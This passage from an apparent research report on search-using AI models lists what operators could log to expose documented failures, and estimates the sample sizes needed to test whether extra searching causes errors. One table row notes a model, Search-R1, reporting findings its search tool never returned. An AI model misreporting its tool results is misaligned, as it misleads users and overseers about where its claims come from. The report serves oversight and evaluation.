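Companies that run these products could settle many of these questions because they can record both the searches and the answers. Each item below would expose a failure that researchers have documented.

| What to log | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Every query, with the identifiers of the documents it returned | The near-duplicate searches in the log of Ning and colleagues |
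| The search tool's raw output, apart from the model's account of it | Search-R1 reporting findings that the tool never returned |
| A draft answer after each search, for a sample of runs | Searches made when the model could already answer, 27% of the total in Luo's test |
| An answer from memory, for the same sample | Search-R1-style models searching on every question they could answer unaided |
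| Why the run ended | The 38% of Tongyi DeepResearch runs that ended without an answer |
| The passage behind each claim, with a saved copy | The misread date and the missing page in *Deep FinResearch Bench* |
| The date and standing of each source | Overruled cases in legal answers, satire in a news answer |
| Model version, retriever settings and some repeated runs | Answers that changed from day to day in the Full Fact test |
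| Tokens and time for each step | The extra tokens that enterprise agents spend on deciding what to do next |

Only the draft answers and the answers from memory measure over-searching directly, while the other items help explain it. Repeated queries are easy to detect and could serve as a warning sign, but some may be sensible checks, and a new query may add nothing useful. Mishra and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of retrieved tokens that were useful, but someone still has to judge which tokens those are.

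Hard questions cause both long runs and wrong answers, so even complete logs could not show by themselves whether extra searches cause errors. An operator could test this by giving a random share of users a lower search limit and comparing the graded answers. The test would need a large sample because the effects reported in controlled tests are often only one or two percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a two-point difference when about half the answers are right takes roughly 10,000 graded questions in each group. Running the same questions under both limits takes fewer. If 8% of the answers change between right and wrong, about 1,600 questions are enough, which is still nearly eight times as many as Magesh and colleagues graded by hand for each tool.
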